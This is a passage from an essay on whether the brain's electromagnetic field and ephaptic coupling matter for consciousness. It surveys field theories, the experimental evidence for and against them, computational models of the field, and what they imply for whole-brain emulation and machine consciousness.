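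A chip that replaces a neuron could fail to reproduce ephaptic coupling. It might receive and send the right signals at every synapse but drive no current through the surrounding fluid. If such chips replaced half the cells in a patch of aligned, synchronised neurons, the patch's field would lose about half its strength, and the remaining neurons might fire at different times. A chip that preserved the brain's full organisation would have to generate the field and respond to it. Seth gives another example, from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Neurons use nitric oxide as a signal, and it passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon substitute would have to detect it at an impractical number of places.

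When Godfrey-Smith presented the argument at New York University in 2023, Chalmers replied with a point from his book *The Conscious Mind*. Neurons are noisy, so the same input does not always produce the same output, and a copy only has to stay within the range of that noise. If a neuron might fire at any time within a two-millisecond window, a chip that fires half a millisecond late can still fire at a time when the neuron itself might have.

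Godfrey-Smith replies that the noise is itself one of a living brain's fine-grained features. Neurons also change as they work, and don't respond to the same stimulus the same way twice. A copy might match a neuron well in any single operation, but small differences would compound as each operation altered the next. He treats this as a further difference between brains and machines, not as a reason to accept a looser standard of sameness.

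The rejoinder shows that the copy and the original would drift apart, but drift alone doesn't show that anything has been lost. Noise would also make two possible futures of the same living brain drift apart, and both would presumably include experience. The difference would have to be systematic and outside the brain's normal variation, for example if the chips kept the network going but lost its large-scale rhythms. The experiments on rhythms have not settled whether that would matter to experience. Godfrey-Smith accepts that his argument does not establish that biology matters, and intends it to remove a reason for thinking that biology cannot matter.

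Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's conclusion also leaves open the possibility that, given the laws of nature, only neurons and similar cells can have the organisation that experience requires. Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith could then agree that the right organisation is enough for experience, but disagree about how much fine detail that organisation includes.

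### Rhythms in a machine

Godfrey-Smith thinks that an artificial system could have experiences, but not if it is an ordinary computer, whatever program it runs. According to Godfrey-Smith's 2026 essay, the rhythms would have to be physically present in the machine and interact with its network of signals; calculating them in a program would not be enough. The sizes and shapes of the machine's parts would have to affect how the rhythms kept going, and the nodes of its network would need something like cell membranes. The machine would also need a point of view, based on sensing and acting. On this account, large language models lack both the rhythms and the point of view, while robots with good senses come closer to having a point of view.

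Mixed-signal neuromorphic chips are a harder case. Their silicon neurons store real charge on capacitors, and if many fired together, the chip would contain a physical rhythm. But the chip delivers spikes by address, so moving a silicon neuron to the other side of the chip would, by design, not change which neurons it influenced. The hardware's shape would therefore barely affect the rhythm.

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel questions whether requirements like these are well enough justified. He offers defenders of biology two options. They can argue that computers will never match some broad ability that consciousness requires, but then they must show, for example, that a computer could not do what a frog does. Or they can accept that computers may match every such ability and still lack experience, but then they must explain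 why fine details of the hardware matter.

Schwitzgebel tentatively places Godfrey-Smith in the first group. The 2026 essay seems closer to the second, because it suggests that a nervous system may make only a fine-grained difference to intelligence but a large difference to feeling. If so, Godfrey-Smith needs to explain why rhythms in particular produce feeling. His main attempt appeals to the resemblance between brain activity and experiential profiles.

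### Seth's biological naturalism

Seth also thinks that biology matters to consciousness, but for different reasons. His biological naturalism holds that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He questions whether the right computations would be enough for consciousness, and lists continuous electromagnetic fields and fine timing among the features of brains that digital computation may not capture exactly. He bases his own view on how living things maintain themselves. Cells constantly rebuild their own parts, and some spikes may protect neurons from harmful chemicals, which would tie a neuron's signals to its metabolism. Seth connects this self-maintenance to prediction, because the brain keeps the body alive by predicting the body's condition and correcting errors. He suggests that emotions and moods arise from these predictions.

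Godfrey-Smith doesn't require a conscious machine to be fully alive, and he rejects the central role that Seth gives to prediction. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), he gives the example of a male funnel-web spider, which can spend years in its den with few surprises but must leave to find a mate. Corals release eggs and sperm into the sea and never learn whether any of them met. Both actions are useful even though they do nothing to make the animal's sensations more predictable.

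Kleiner raises a different problem for Seth in *Defining Biological Naturalism*: most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine could have those properties without being alive, and Seth would need another reason to restrict consciousness to living things.

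## Theories that identify experience with the brain's electromagnetic field

Unlike Godfrey-Smith's view, field theories of consciousness hold that neurons matter to experience because they generate the brain's electromagnetic field. Lindahl (2016), in *Consciousness and Neural Force Fields*, observes that these theories are often vague and that they differ on whether the field is identical with consciousness or is its substrate, the physical thing that carries it.

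### Köhler's theory and the metal inserts

The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century argued that people perceive organised wholes, such as a circle in a ring of dots, rather than collections of separate sensations. Wolfgang Köhler, one of the movement's founders, proposed that fields in the brain are isomorphic with (share the structure of) what a person perceives. McFadden's *Carving Nature at its Joints* (2023) treats this proposal as a forerunner of modern field theories. In 1949 Köhler and Richard Held recorded steady voltages from a person's skull, hoping to find such a field, as Spillmann (1999) recounts in *From elements to perception*.

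If perception depends on currents spreading through the cortex, changing how the cortex conducts should distort what an animal sees. In 1951 Karl Lashley and two colleagues tested this by putting gold foil strips and metal pins into the visual cortex of monkeys. The metal should have given the currents an easy path, short-circuiting the field, but the monkeys' vision did not suffer. Hunt and MacIver quote the group's conclusion that currents of the kind Köhler described are "not an important factor in cerebral integration". Berlucchi and Marzi (2024), in *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, write that Lashley found field theory acceptable in principle and thought that neighbouring neurons interacted mostly outside their synapses.

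In 1957, Roger Sperry, who had worked under Lashley, described his group's experiments on cats. The group filled the visual cortex with tantalum wires, which stayed there for months and had no measurable effect on vision, even on difficult pattern discriminations the cats had learned beforehand. The group also inserted insulating mica plates to block the currents. This caused some impairment, but control experiments linked it to tissue damage, not to the insulation. Finally, the group made criss-cross knife cuts through the visual cortex. Four weeks after the heaviest cutting, one cat was performing only slightly below its earlier standard.

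These results are strong evidence against Köhler's version of the theory. If seeing a triangle requires a current pattern with the structure of a triangle, a cortex full of metal should make triangles hard to recognise. The results are weaker evidence against the idea that fields act on neurons at all. The mica plates stood vertically, parallel to the pyramidal cells, so they would have blocked sideways currents but left much of the current along the cells in place. The metal may also have been a poor short circuit for steady currents, because ions carry current in the fluid and electrons carry it in the metal, and a small steady voltage drives little current between the two. Sperry reports no measurement of how much the inserts changed the field.

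The knife cuts are stronger evidence against theories that rely on fibres running sideways through the cortex than against field theories, because fields can cross a cut. But the cuts left fibres intact beneath the cortex, and these could have connected the pieces.

MacIver (2022) defends field theories differently in *Consciousness and inward electromagnetic field interactions*, arguing that a shield on the brain's surface affects only the outward part of the field. Because the skull resists current, most of it flows inward, where the fields of many regions overlap and could unify the mind. However, Sperry's wires and plates were inside the cortex, and Hunt and MacIver themselves say that Lashley's pins were too. A dipole's field also weakens steeply with distance, so little of it would reach the centre of the brain. MacIver notes that deep electrodes record signals as large as surface ones,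 or larger, but nearby neurons could produce these.

Hunt and MacIver's 2026 review drops the distinction between inward and outward fields. It attributes the failure of Lashley's experiment to the field permeating the whole tissue. That would explain why a local disturbance leaves the field elsewhere intact, but not why monkeys could still see when the field in the visual cortex itself was disturbed.

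### McFadden's loop

Johnjoe McFadden of the University of Surrey first published the conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) theory in 2000. *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (McFadden, 2020) describes a three-stage loop.

1. **Neurons write to the field.** Synchronised neurons dominate it, because their contributions add up instead of cancelling.
2. **The field integrates.** Its value at each point depends on many sources at once. McFadden identifies consciousness with the information that the field combines in this way.
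3. **Neurons read the field.** It shifts the timing of those already close to threshold, and their currents then change the field.

According to *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, a comparison of field theories, McFadden expects many neurons to be near their firing threshold when someone is undecided, for example about whether to raise a hand, so a weak field could tip the decision. He identifies this influence with free will, although he regards the process as entirely causal.

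Over longer distances, the loop depends on synapses. McFadden estimates that one neuron's field affects a region only about 80 micrometres across, containing at most about 200 other neurons. For a conscious thought to spread further, chains of synchronised neurons have to regenerate the field along the way.

McFadden uses this feedback to explain why conscious perception often seems to start abruptly as a stimulus becomes stronger. A few synchronised neurons produce too weak a field to recruit others. Above some threshold, the field recruits more neurons, which strengthen it further. A simple feedback model shows how much this requires. If other causes produce an amount of synchrony S₀, and each pass round the loop adds back a fraction G of it, the total is

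S = S₀ (1 + G + G² + …) = S₀ / (1 − G)

With G at 0.05, the loop adds only about 5 per cent to synchrony. But if synapses already feed back 0.9, which amplifies synchrony tenfold, another 0.05 from the field raises the amplification to twentyfold. A weak field could therefore have a large effect in a network that synapses have brought close to the threshold. Nobody has measured these fractions in an awake brain.

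The theory also covers learning. According to it, a beginner at the piano needs the field's small effects on neurons to hit the right notes at the right times. Practice strengthens the synapses between neurons that fire together, until the network can produce the movements without the field. After that the field only interferes, which would explain why thinking about a well-learned movement can spoil it.

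McFadden's explanation of why people can't do two conscious tasks at once is less convincing. He compares two thoughts in one field to the ripples from two stones thrown into a pond. But small ripples pass through each other and continue unchanged, so two patterns can coexist in the same medium. If two thoughts disrupt each other, the disruption must come from the neurons that respond to both.

In one study he cites, spikes in two early visual areas of awake monkeys did not vary with whether the monkeys perceived a target, but the LFP between roughly 9 and 30 cycles per second did. That fits a theory in which the field is conscious. However, synaptic signals from other brain areas also shape the LFP, so the LFP could vary with perception because those signals do, even if the field has no effect.

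### Pockett's patterns

Susan Pockett, a neurophysiologist, published a similar theory in the same year as McFadden. In it, each conscious experience is identical with a particular pattern in the field. In *Midwifing a Science of Consciousness*, Pockett calls this pattern four-dimensional, with time as the fourth dimension. Unlike McFadden, Pockett does not require the pattern to affect neurons, so a pattern that is the experience of red would still be that experience if it had no effect on any neuron.

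Pockett (2023), in *What are Conscious Sensations?*, argues for treating consciousness as a thing instead of a process. Pockett claims that processes are abstract, so anyone who identifies consciousness with a process makes it non-physical and is unknowingly a dualist. A functionalist can reply that digestion is also a process, yet it consists entirely of physical events in the gut, and we can avoid dualism about it without identifying it with a substance or a field.

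Pockett's theory does not depend on the strength of ephaptic coupling, so weak or negative results don't count against it. The disadvantage is that experience then has no effect on what people say about it. When someone says "I see red", the neurons that control speech produce the words in response to other neurons, not to the electromagnetic pattern that is the experience. If an experimenter removed the pattern but kept all the neurons firing as before, the person would still report seeing red. On Pockett's view, the report would be false, but nothing the person said or did would reveal this.

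### John, Hales and Ericson, and Hunt and Schooler

The neurophysiologist E. Roy John argued that a stimulus shows up in the brain as a coordinated departure from random firing across many regions, and that a field resonating through a core set of brain structures combines these departures into one experience. His proposal helps explain why a strong field need not be conscious, since experience would depend on how the activity departs from randomness.

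Colin Hales and Marissa Ericson argue more broadly that the brain is an electromagnetic object from the atoms up, so every theory of consciousness is already about electromagnetic fields. In *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don't Think, About Consciousness*, Kitchener and Hales (2022) write that fields fill at least 14,999 parts in 15,000 of the space an atom occupies. They count membranes, synapses, chemical reactions and the pressure of a finger on a table as field phenomena. On this view, the field therefore cannot be a mere side effect of the brain's matter.

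Kitchener and Hales acknowledge that the same reasoning applies to a pancreas or a rock. They leave open which arrangements of the field produce experience and say their proposal does not invalidate any existing theory. The proposal therefore does not particularly support the view that the extracellular field is what matters for experience. A theory that identifies consciousness with signals at synapses would also count as a field theory in this sense.

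Tamlyn Hunt and Jonathan Schooler also try to explain how small minds combine. Their general resonance theory starts from panpsychism, the view that even very simple physical things have some trace of experience. They propose that things that oscillate at a shared frequency form a larger conscious whole, whose extent depends on the slowest resonance that all its parts share. In a brain, the relevant resonance is mostly synchrony in the electromagnetic field.

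### Does one field make one experience?

All these theories draw support from the binding problem, in the broad sense of how a large number of neurons can give rise to a single experience. Their main argument is that the brain's electromagnetic field is a single whole, unlike the separate neurons that produce it.

McFadden develops this with the example of a logic gate. An AND gate combines two inputs, giving an output of 1 only if both are 1, but the output comes slightly later, when the inputs may have changed. A computer that recognises an actress's face uses a long chain of such steps, and by the time it outputs her name, its first gates may be processing the next photograph. There may therefore be no moment at which all the information about her face is together. McFadden calls this integration in time. He argues that a field integrates information in space, because its value at any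 point reflects all the surrounding charges at the same moment.

McFadden objects that a gate's one-bit output can't encode both its inputs. A field's value at a single point can't encode the separate contributions of its sources either. The voltage there is 2 microvolts whether two sources contribute 1 microvolt each or one contributes 2 and the other nothing, and a neuron at that point is affected the same way in both cases. The pattern across the whole field preserves more information, but it consists of different values in different places, as does the pattern of firing across a group of neurons.

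A defender could reply that the field's values at different points depend on one another, whereas the states of separate neurons can be independent. In a region of uniform tissue without sources, the voltages at its boundary determine the voltage everywhere inside. But temperatures in a steadily heated block of metal obey the same equation, and few people would conclude that the block has a unified experience.

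Sharing a field does not merge the information in it. Thousands of radio stations broadcast through one electromagnetic field, and their programmes stay separate because each receiver selects a frequency. McFadden uses the example of many phones picking up the same television signal to show that information can be available in many places, but the example also shows that unrelated signals can occupy the same space without merging.

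Adding the neurons' contributions together also does not show which colour belongs with which shape. Synchrony might, as in the gamma hypothesis, but then the timing of the neurons would pair the features, rather than the field. A field theorist could avoid this problem by applying the argument only to the unity of the whole scene, but some other mechanism would then have to pair the features.

In *A new variant of the electromagnetic field theory of consciousness*, Strupp (2024) acknowledges that a theory has to explain the differences within experience as well as its unity, and argues that electromagnetic interactions can provide both.

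### Addition is not enough for an AND gate

Classical electromagnetic fields obey superposition, which means that the fields of two sources simply add. This limits what a field can compute by itself. Let F(a, b) be the change in the field at some point when two sources are on (1) or off (0). Superposition requires

F(1, 1) = F(1, 0) + F(0, 1)

An AND gate requires both terms on the right to be 0 and the term on the left to be 1, which no sum of fields can satisfy. McFadden's own design for a field-based AND gate avoids this problem by having the receiver apply the AND rule. In the brain, that receiver would be a neuron, which fires only if the summed voltages reach its threshold.

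McFadden can reply that the theory describes a loop that has always included neurons. Addition is also useful. A lens performs a complicated mathematical operation on light, the Fourier transform, using only superposition, and McFadden suggests that fields in the brain could perform similar operations. But the extracellular field is near-static and does not form light-like waves at the scale of a brain. The field at a neuron is a sum of nearby activity, weighted by distance and orientation. That sum could be useful to the neuron, but it is far from an algorithm that runs in the field alone.

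A related objection is that the field contains no information of its own. The brain's currents, together with the conductivity of its tissue, determine the field. If X is what the person is looking at, J the currents and E the field those currents produce, information theory gives

I(X; E) ≤ I(X; J)

Here I(X; E) is the amount of information about X that the field carries. It can't exceed the amount in the currents, and it is often less, because some active neurons contribute very little to the field.

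Field theorists can accept that the field adds no information, because they claim only that it holds the same information in a different form. A map may contain no more information than a list of coordinates, but it makes it easier to see which towns are close together. That works because someone can look at the whole map, whereas each neuron responds only to the voltages along its own membrane and not to the whole field.

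McFadden argues that consciousness is what integrated information feels like from within, so nothing outside the field needs to observe it. He draws on David Chalmers's suggestion that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. The position is coherent, but it adds a basic assumption to the physics, and a functionalist could assume the same about information that neurons integrate over time.

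### The boundary problem

If a single field explains why an experience is unified, it is not obvious why the unity stops at the edge of one brain. *Don't forget the boundary problem!* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) credits the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg with the first detailed account of this difficulty, known as the boundary problem. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had raised it in 1951, when he asked why a unified consciousness belongs to a body and not to a cell or a political state. The problem affects any theory that explains binding, but it is especially awkward for field theories because, as McFadden says, the universe has only one electromagnetic field.

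McFadden argues that fields weaken so quickly with distance that one person's brain has almost no effect on another's. He also addresses split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. In some tests these patients behave as if they had two separate minds, although their hemispheres still lie side by side in the same field. McFadden proposes that conscious information crosses between the hemispheres only through chains of synchronised neurons, which need the fibres.

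Sperry's experiments on cats show how much depends on those fibres. When cats with an intact corpus callosum learned to tell two pedals apart by touch with one forepaw, 70 to 80 per cent of the learning transferred to the other paw. After Sperry's group cut the corpus callosum, none of it transferred. In other cats, the group also cut the crossed fibres from the eyes, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. These cats could learn opposite visual rules with their two eyes without confusing them.

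The results fit McFadden's account of a short-range field, but they weaken the argument from binding. Sharing a field seems not to be enough to give two hemispheres one mind, whereas the right fibres are enough, so the fibres seem to explain the unity of the mind better than the field does.

A field fades gradually with distance, so distance does not give it a sharp edge either. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy look for one in the field's topology, the way its parts connect. They propose that fields can divide into enclosed pockets and that each pocket could be one subject of experience. Two points are either in the same pocket or not, even though the field's strength varies smoothly. The two also want a boundary on which all observers agree, because moving observers can disagree about how much of a field is electric or magnetic. They argue that such a pocket could act as a whole on its parts, which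 would give experience a role in behaviour.

Two equal positive charges create a simple topological boundary. Field lines from each charge bend away from the other, and none cross the plane halfway between them, so the plane divides the lines into two groups. The field still changes smoothly across the plane, and a neuron there would detect nothing special. A brain contains vast numbers of sources and sinks, so it might contain vast numbers of such boundaries. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy would need to show that some pockets are about the size of a human experience and last long enough to matter. They present the idea as a concept and outline simulations and experiments to test it.

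In Hunt and Schooler's theory, the slowest shared resonance sets the boundary. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that singers in a choir and people dancing together also share slow rhythms. If each level of resonance has its own consciousness, a choir could be conscious as well as its singers. If not, Hunt and Schooler would need to explain why resonance between people doesn't count.

Another question is which fields are conscious. McFadden denies that a toaster's field is conscious, because it is too simple and cannot communicate thoughts. But those conditions concern what the field represents and does, so a functionalist could apply them to a system without a field.

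### Scanners, magnets and power lines

If experience is an electromagnetic field, strong fields from outside might be expected to disturb it. People live among power lines, phones and radio transmitters without noticing any effect on their thoughts. One reply, which *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review of many theories, attributes to supporters of McFadden's theory, is that the brain's conducting fluid protects it. For slowly alternating electric fields, this is largely correct. The field inside a sphere of tissue is approximately

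E = 3ε₀ωE₀ / σ

where E₀ is the field outside, ω is 2π times its frequency, σ is the tissue's conductivity and ε₀ is a constant, 8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre. A strong field of 10,000 V/m alternating 50 times a second, as might occur under a high-voltage line, becomes about 0.0002 V/m inside. A person standing on the ground concentrates the field more than a sphere does, but what reaches the brain is still well below the brain's own fields.

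Conducting fluid does not block magnetic fields. A common hospital scanner applies 3 tesla, more than a trillion times the brain's magnetic field measured outside the head. MacIver notes that strong scanners can cause dizziness and affect thinking. But one of the studies MacIver cites attributes the dizziness to the magnet's force on currents in the fluid of the inner ear, an explanation that does not require the brain's field to be conscious.

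McFadden's theory can explain why MRI scanners have so little effect. A scanner's steady magnetic field induces no electric field in a still head. Its switching coils do induce electric fields of up to a few volts per metre, but these alternate around a thousand times a second, too fast for a neuron's membrane to follow well. If neurons barely respond to the scanner's fields, those fields should barely affect thoughts or actions.

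This reply is less useful to Pockett, whose theory doesn't require field patterns to affect neurons. A scanner greatly changes the total field in the brain, whether or not neurons respond. Pockett could answer that only certain patterns are experiences, and that the original pattern is still present as one component of the total. The theory would then need a rule for separating that component from the rest. Even if the scanner did alter someone's experience, Pockett's theory gives no reason to expect that they could report it.

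Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil against the head delivers brief magnetic pulses, can make a muscle twitch or interrupt vision. It typically induces an electric field of around 100 V/m, which is strong enough to make neurons fire outright, compared with a few volts per metre for most natural rhythms. McFadden wrongly describes TMS fields as similar in strength to the brain's own, and treats their effects as evidence that fields influence thought. But because TMS makes neurons fire, any theory in which thought depends on neurons predicts such effects. The experiments in which weak currents shifted the timing of monkeys' spikes are better evidence for McFadden's loop, but they did not test what the monkeys experienced.

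### Predictions that could separate the theories

Many of the predictions that field theorists cite also follow from theories based on neurons. McFadden predicts that consciousness should correlate more with synchrony than with firing rates. But neurons that fire together also have stronger effects through synapses. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory, who think information becomes conscious when a network of neurons broadcasts it across the brain, expect synchrony too. MacIver reports that a three-dimensional plot of EEG signals looks like a sphere in awake people and flattens into a cigar shape under deep anaesthesia. Since neurons produce the EEG, a change in how they fire would have the same result.

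McFadden argues that conscious information differs from unconscious information by causing stronger disturbances in the brain's electromagnetic field, provided they can influence neurons' firing. Existing measurements fit this poorly. In rodents, the strongest everyday fields are the sharp waves of the hippocampus, which occur mostly during quiet rest and sleep. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides have severe memory problems but remain conscious. The slow oscillation of deep sleep also has a stronger field than waking gamma rhythms.

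Epileptic seizures produce very strong fields but often cause unconsciousness. McFadden's explanation is that the neurons are so synchronised that the field carries no information about the world. This is reasonable, but it means that field strength alone cannot be the criterion for consciousness, and the theory also needs a measure of information.

McFadden also links the field to intelligence. In 2020 he argued that conventional computers had shown no sign of general intelligence because they lack a conscious field, and that understanding language requires the integration in space that a field provides. Language models running on ordinary digital chips now understand language well and solve hard problems in many steps, so neither ability requires such a field. This removes a reason for thinking that the field does something neurons and circuits cannot, although human brains may still use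 one and the models may still lack experience.

McFadden lists one prediction that nobody had tested by 2020. When a person makes a decision about a stimulus, the EEG shows a wave called the P300. Radio or microwave fields of the right shape should strengthen or suppress the response that normally accompanies this wave, depending on their frequency and phase. Such fields usually alternate millions of times faster than the P300, so it is unclear how neurons would follow them, and a slower field would be a fairer test. Even a positive result would show only that fields influence decisions, which someone who locates experience in neurons could accept.

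To test the identity claim itself, an experimenter would have to vary the field and the firing of neurons separately. The table shows what each kind of theory implies for three such experiments. No one has done any of them in a person.

| Experiment | Theories based on neurons | McFadden | Pockett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the field and let firing change | Experience changes only if firing does | Experience and voluntary actions change | Experience changes, but reports change only if firing does |
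| Cancel the field and keep firing the same by other means | Experience stays the same | Experience changes | Experience changes |
| Recreate the field with electrodes, without neurons | No experience | No experience unless the field can drive actions | The same experience |

A version of the first experiment may become possible in animals, and it could show whether McFadden's loop affects behaviour. The second experiment would distinguish the theories more sharply, but if every neuron fires as before, the person will say and do exactly the same things, so the experimenter could not tell from their behaviour or reports whether their experience had changed.

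## Whether calculating the field would be enough

A program can include ephaptic coupling without producing an extracellular field. It only has to calculate how the field would change each neuron's voltage and use the result to calculate the neuron's next spike. Researchers already do this in several ways, some of which are much more detailed and require much more computation than others. But people who agree that such a calculation is accurate can still disagree about whether it leaves anything out.

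### An extra term for each neuron

Cunha, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Can ephapticity contribute to the brain complexity?*, use one of the simplest methods. They start from the quadratic integrate-and-fire model, which describes a neuron by a single voltage that climbs faster as it rises and resets after each spike. For neuron i, their equation is

dVi/dt = aVi² + bVi + Ii − Σj cij (Vi − Vj)

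Here a and b describe the membrane, and Ii is the neuron's input, including from synapses. The last term, the ephaptic one, adds up the influence of every other neuron j and pulls neuron i's voltage towards theirs, with a weight cij that shrinks with distance.

Most of the simulations had 100 neurons. Switching on the ephaptic term made the network's average voltage more complex (less predictable across a range of timescales) when synapses were weak, and less complex when they were strong. The neurons were unusually easy to influence because the group set their constant input to 9.5, just above the level at which a cell with average parameters starts firing on its own (b²/4a, which is 9 in this model).

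The equation is also a poor description of a field. Its weights are inversely proportional to distance, so a cell ten places away has a tenth of the influence of the nearest neighbour, whereas with a dipole's field it would have a thousandth. The model gives each neuron only one voltage, so it leaves out orientation. The ephaptic term depends on Vi − Vj, as does the current through a gap junction, so it is mathematically equivalent to a network of weak gap junctions. It always draws voltages together, but the real coupling between a fly's smell neurons is inhibitory.

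### Solving for the voltage on both sides of the membrane

More detailed models represent the shape of each cell. In *An Evaluation of the Accuracy of Classical Models*, Tveito, Jæger and colleagues (2017) examined the usual procedure, which uses cable theory to calculate the membrane voltage and then volume conduction theory to calculate the voltage in the fluid around the cells. This is enough to predict what an electrode would record, but the voltage in the fluid never affects the simulated neurons.

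Jæger (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, closes the loop. Jæger and Aslak Tveito, both at the Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo, use a method called EMI, for extracellular, membrane and intracellular. It solves three equations together:

Inside each cell: ∇·(σi∇Vi) = 0

In the fluid: ∇·(σe∇Ve) = 0

At the membrane: Cm ∂(Vi − Ve)/∂t = Im − Iion

In the first two equations, any current entering a small volume must leave it, and σi and σe are the conductivities inside and outside the cell. In the third, Im is the total current crossing the membrane and Iion is the part that flows through channels. The rest charges the membrane, whose capacitance is Cm. Because Im leaves the cell and enters the fluid, a change on either side affects the other. The program divides the cells and fluid into a fine three-dimensional mesh and updates the voltages every hundredth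 of a millisecond.

Jæger and Tveito simulated two Purkinje cells with no synapse or gap junction between them. Both fired spontaneously about 32 times a second, and one started 5 milliseconds behind the other. When the initial segments of their axons, where spikes begin, were 1 micrometre apart, the cells synchronised fully in about 8 seconds. At 5 micrometres their spikes settled about 1.2 milliseconds apart, and at 10 micrometres about 1.8 milliseconds apart. In fluid with a fifth of the normal conductivity, the cells synchronised in under a second at the 1-micrometre spacing.

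Each spike shifted the cells' relative timing by only 0.02 milliseconds on average, since they took roughly 250 spikes to close a gap of 5 milliseconds. The two simulated cells had the same natural rhythm, which makes synchrony easy. If their natural rates differed by 1 per cent, they would drift apart by about 0.3 milliseconds per spike, which is probably too much for such weak coupling to correct.

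In Jæger and Tveito's simulations, one cell could make a silent neighbour fire only when they cut the fluid's conductivity to a twentieth of its normal value for Purkinje cells, or a fiftieth for pyramidal cells. They conclude that ephaptic coupling between neurons is more likely to adjust the timing of spikes than to trigger them. The simulations modelled only two cells at a time rather than a network, used simplified cell shapes, and kept ion concentrations constant, which leaves out the build-up of potassium.

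### How the cost grows

Cunha and colleagues' method becomes impractical for large networks because it calculates an influence for every pair of neurons. With N neurons, each step in time requires

N(N − 1) ≈ N²

calculations, so doubling the number of neurons quadruples the work. For 100 neurons that is 9,900 per step. For the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain, it is about 7 × 10²¹. With steps of one millisecond, a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ calculations a second would need almost three months to simulate one second of brain activity.

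Ignoring distant pairs would save most of this work. McFadden estimates that one neuron's field reaches at most about 200 others, which would leave about 2 × 10¹³ pairs per step. But this shortcut would discard the many individually negligible contributions that together make up a population's field.

A shared grid avoids the problem. The program divides the brain's volume into small compartments and repeats three operations at each step.

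1. Each neuron adds its membrane currents to the compartments it passes through.
2. The program solves for the voltage in every compartment. Each one exchanges current directly only with its neighbours.
3. Each neuron takes its outside voltage from the compartments along its length.

Calculating the field doesn't require computing the interaction between each pair of neurons separately. At a fixed density of cells, doubling the number of neurons doubles the volume and, with an efficient solver, roughly doubles the computation.

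The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, published an estimate for a whole human brain in Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap to brain emulation. Compartments 10 micrometres across would number about 1.4 × 10¹². Each needs 12 numbers to describe its state and conductivity, so at one byte per number the grid takes up

1.4 × 10¹² × 12 bytes ≈ 17 terabytes

That would fit in the memory of about 60 of the largest AI chips of 2025. If updating a compartment took 100 calculations, the same supercomputer could update the grid for one second of brain activity in about 0.14 seconds. Simulating the neurons would take additional time. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the grid would need about as much processing as a detailed model of every neuron and glial cell (the brain's supporting cells).

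A grid this coarse can represent the field of a population but not the narrow gaps in which Jæger and Tveito's cells synchronised. With compartments 1 micrometre across, the grid would have a thousand times as many and need about 17 petabytes. A practical program might use the coarse grid almost everywhere and a fine mesh only around structures such as the start of a Purkinje cell's axon.

### Plans for whole-brain emulation

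Whole-brain emulation is a proposal to copy a particular brain into a computer in enough detail for the copy to work the same way. In their roadmap for it, Sandberg and Bostrom rated the need for synaptic adaptation "very likely", for ephaptic effects only "possible", and for quantum computation "very unlikely". They expected ephaptic effects to matter only locally, because most of the brain has plenty of extracellular space and insulating myelin. They also noted that everyday electric fields have little effect on the nervous system. However, conducting tissue largely screens out those fields. The roadmap also predates the experiments of 2010 and 2011 in which fields of natural strength altered activity in slices of cortex.

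Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, list requirements for a minimal emulation, including an accurate map of synapses, diverse cell types and chemical modulation, but their table has no entry for the extracellular field. They leave it to experiments to determine which biological details are necessary. The accompanying website, State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (2025), accepts point neurons, which have a single voltage each, as a minimum. An emulation could therefore meet this standard without being able to represent ephaptic coupling properly. People in the field do discuss ephaptic coupling, and Douglas (2024), in *Ephaptic Coupling @ Whole Brain Emulation Workshop 2024*, devoted a session to it.

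An emulation that leaves out the field might not show obvious errors at first, because modellers adjust its synapses until its activity matches recordings. If two neighbouring cells fire together partly because of the field, the fitted synapses between them would be slightly too strong. The emulation might then work well for waking activity but fail in deep sleep, when the field is stronger. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the system's internal causes. By that standard, the adjusted synapses would be a fault even when the outputs were correct.

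Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, suggest choosing what to include in an emulation by testing the emulated person on a wide range of skills and weighing any improvement against the resources it requires. For ephaptic coupling, this means running the same emulation with and without the field and comparing the results.

### A calculated field and a physical one

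Suppose an emulation passes every such test and spikes in the same patterns as the original brain. Linssen and Koene, who work for a foundation that promotes brain emulation, write that such a simulated brain "would experience sensations". They take this as a premise and leave the objections to others. The premise fits functionalism because the calculated voltage has the same role as the real one, growing when many simulated neurons act together and shifting their next spikes.

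A field theorist would say that the calculation describes a field without creating one. A stored number that represents 3 V/m exerts no force on any charge. The computer has its own electromagnetic fields, but their pattern depends on its circuit layout and on where the program stores its data. Moving the data to another part of the memory would change those fields without changing the simulated brain.

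The philosopher John Searle similarly argued that a computer simulating a stomach does not digest pizza. A functionalist can reply that simulating some processes also carries them out, since a program that simulates a pocket calculator produces real sums. The disagreement is partly about whether experience is more like digestion or arithmetic, and even a perfect simulation would not settle that question.

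A third answer comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced. It measures consciousness by how a system's physical parts affect one another, counting what they could do as well as what they actually do. In an ordinary computer, those parts are transistors, not simulated neurons. Adding an ephaptic term changes the program but not the machine's physical structure, so under this theory it does not make the machine more conscious. Unlike field theories, integrated information theory does not require a brain-like field, so a machine could be conscious if its parts affected one another in the right way through wires.

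### Replaying a brain's activity

*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) describes a thought experiment that illustrates these differences. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a machine records every spike of every neuron in their brain. The experimenters then play the recording back in three steps.

1. Electrodes force each neuron to repeat its recorded spikes, overriding any other influence on it. The participant presses the button again.
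2. The experimenters block every synapse in the brain with light and repeat the replay. The neurons still fire as before, because the electrodes control them.
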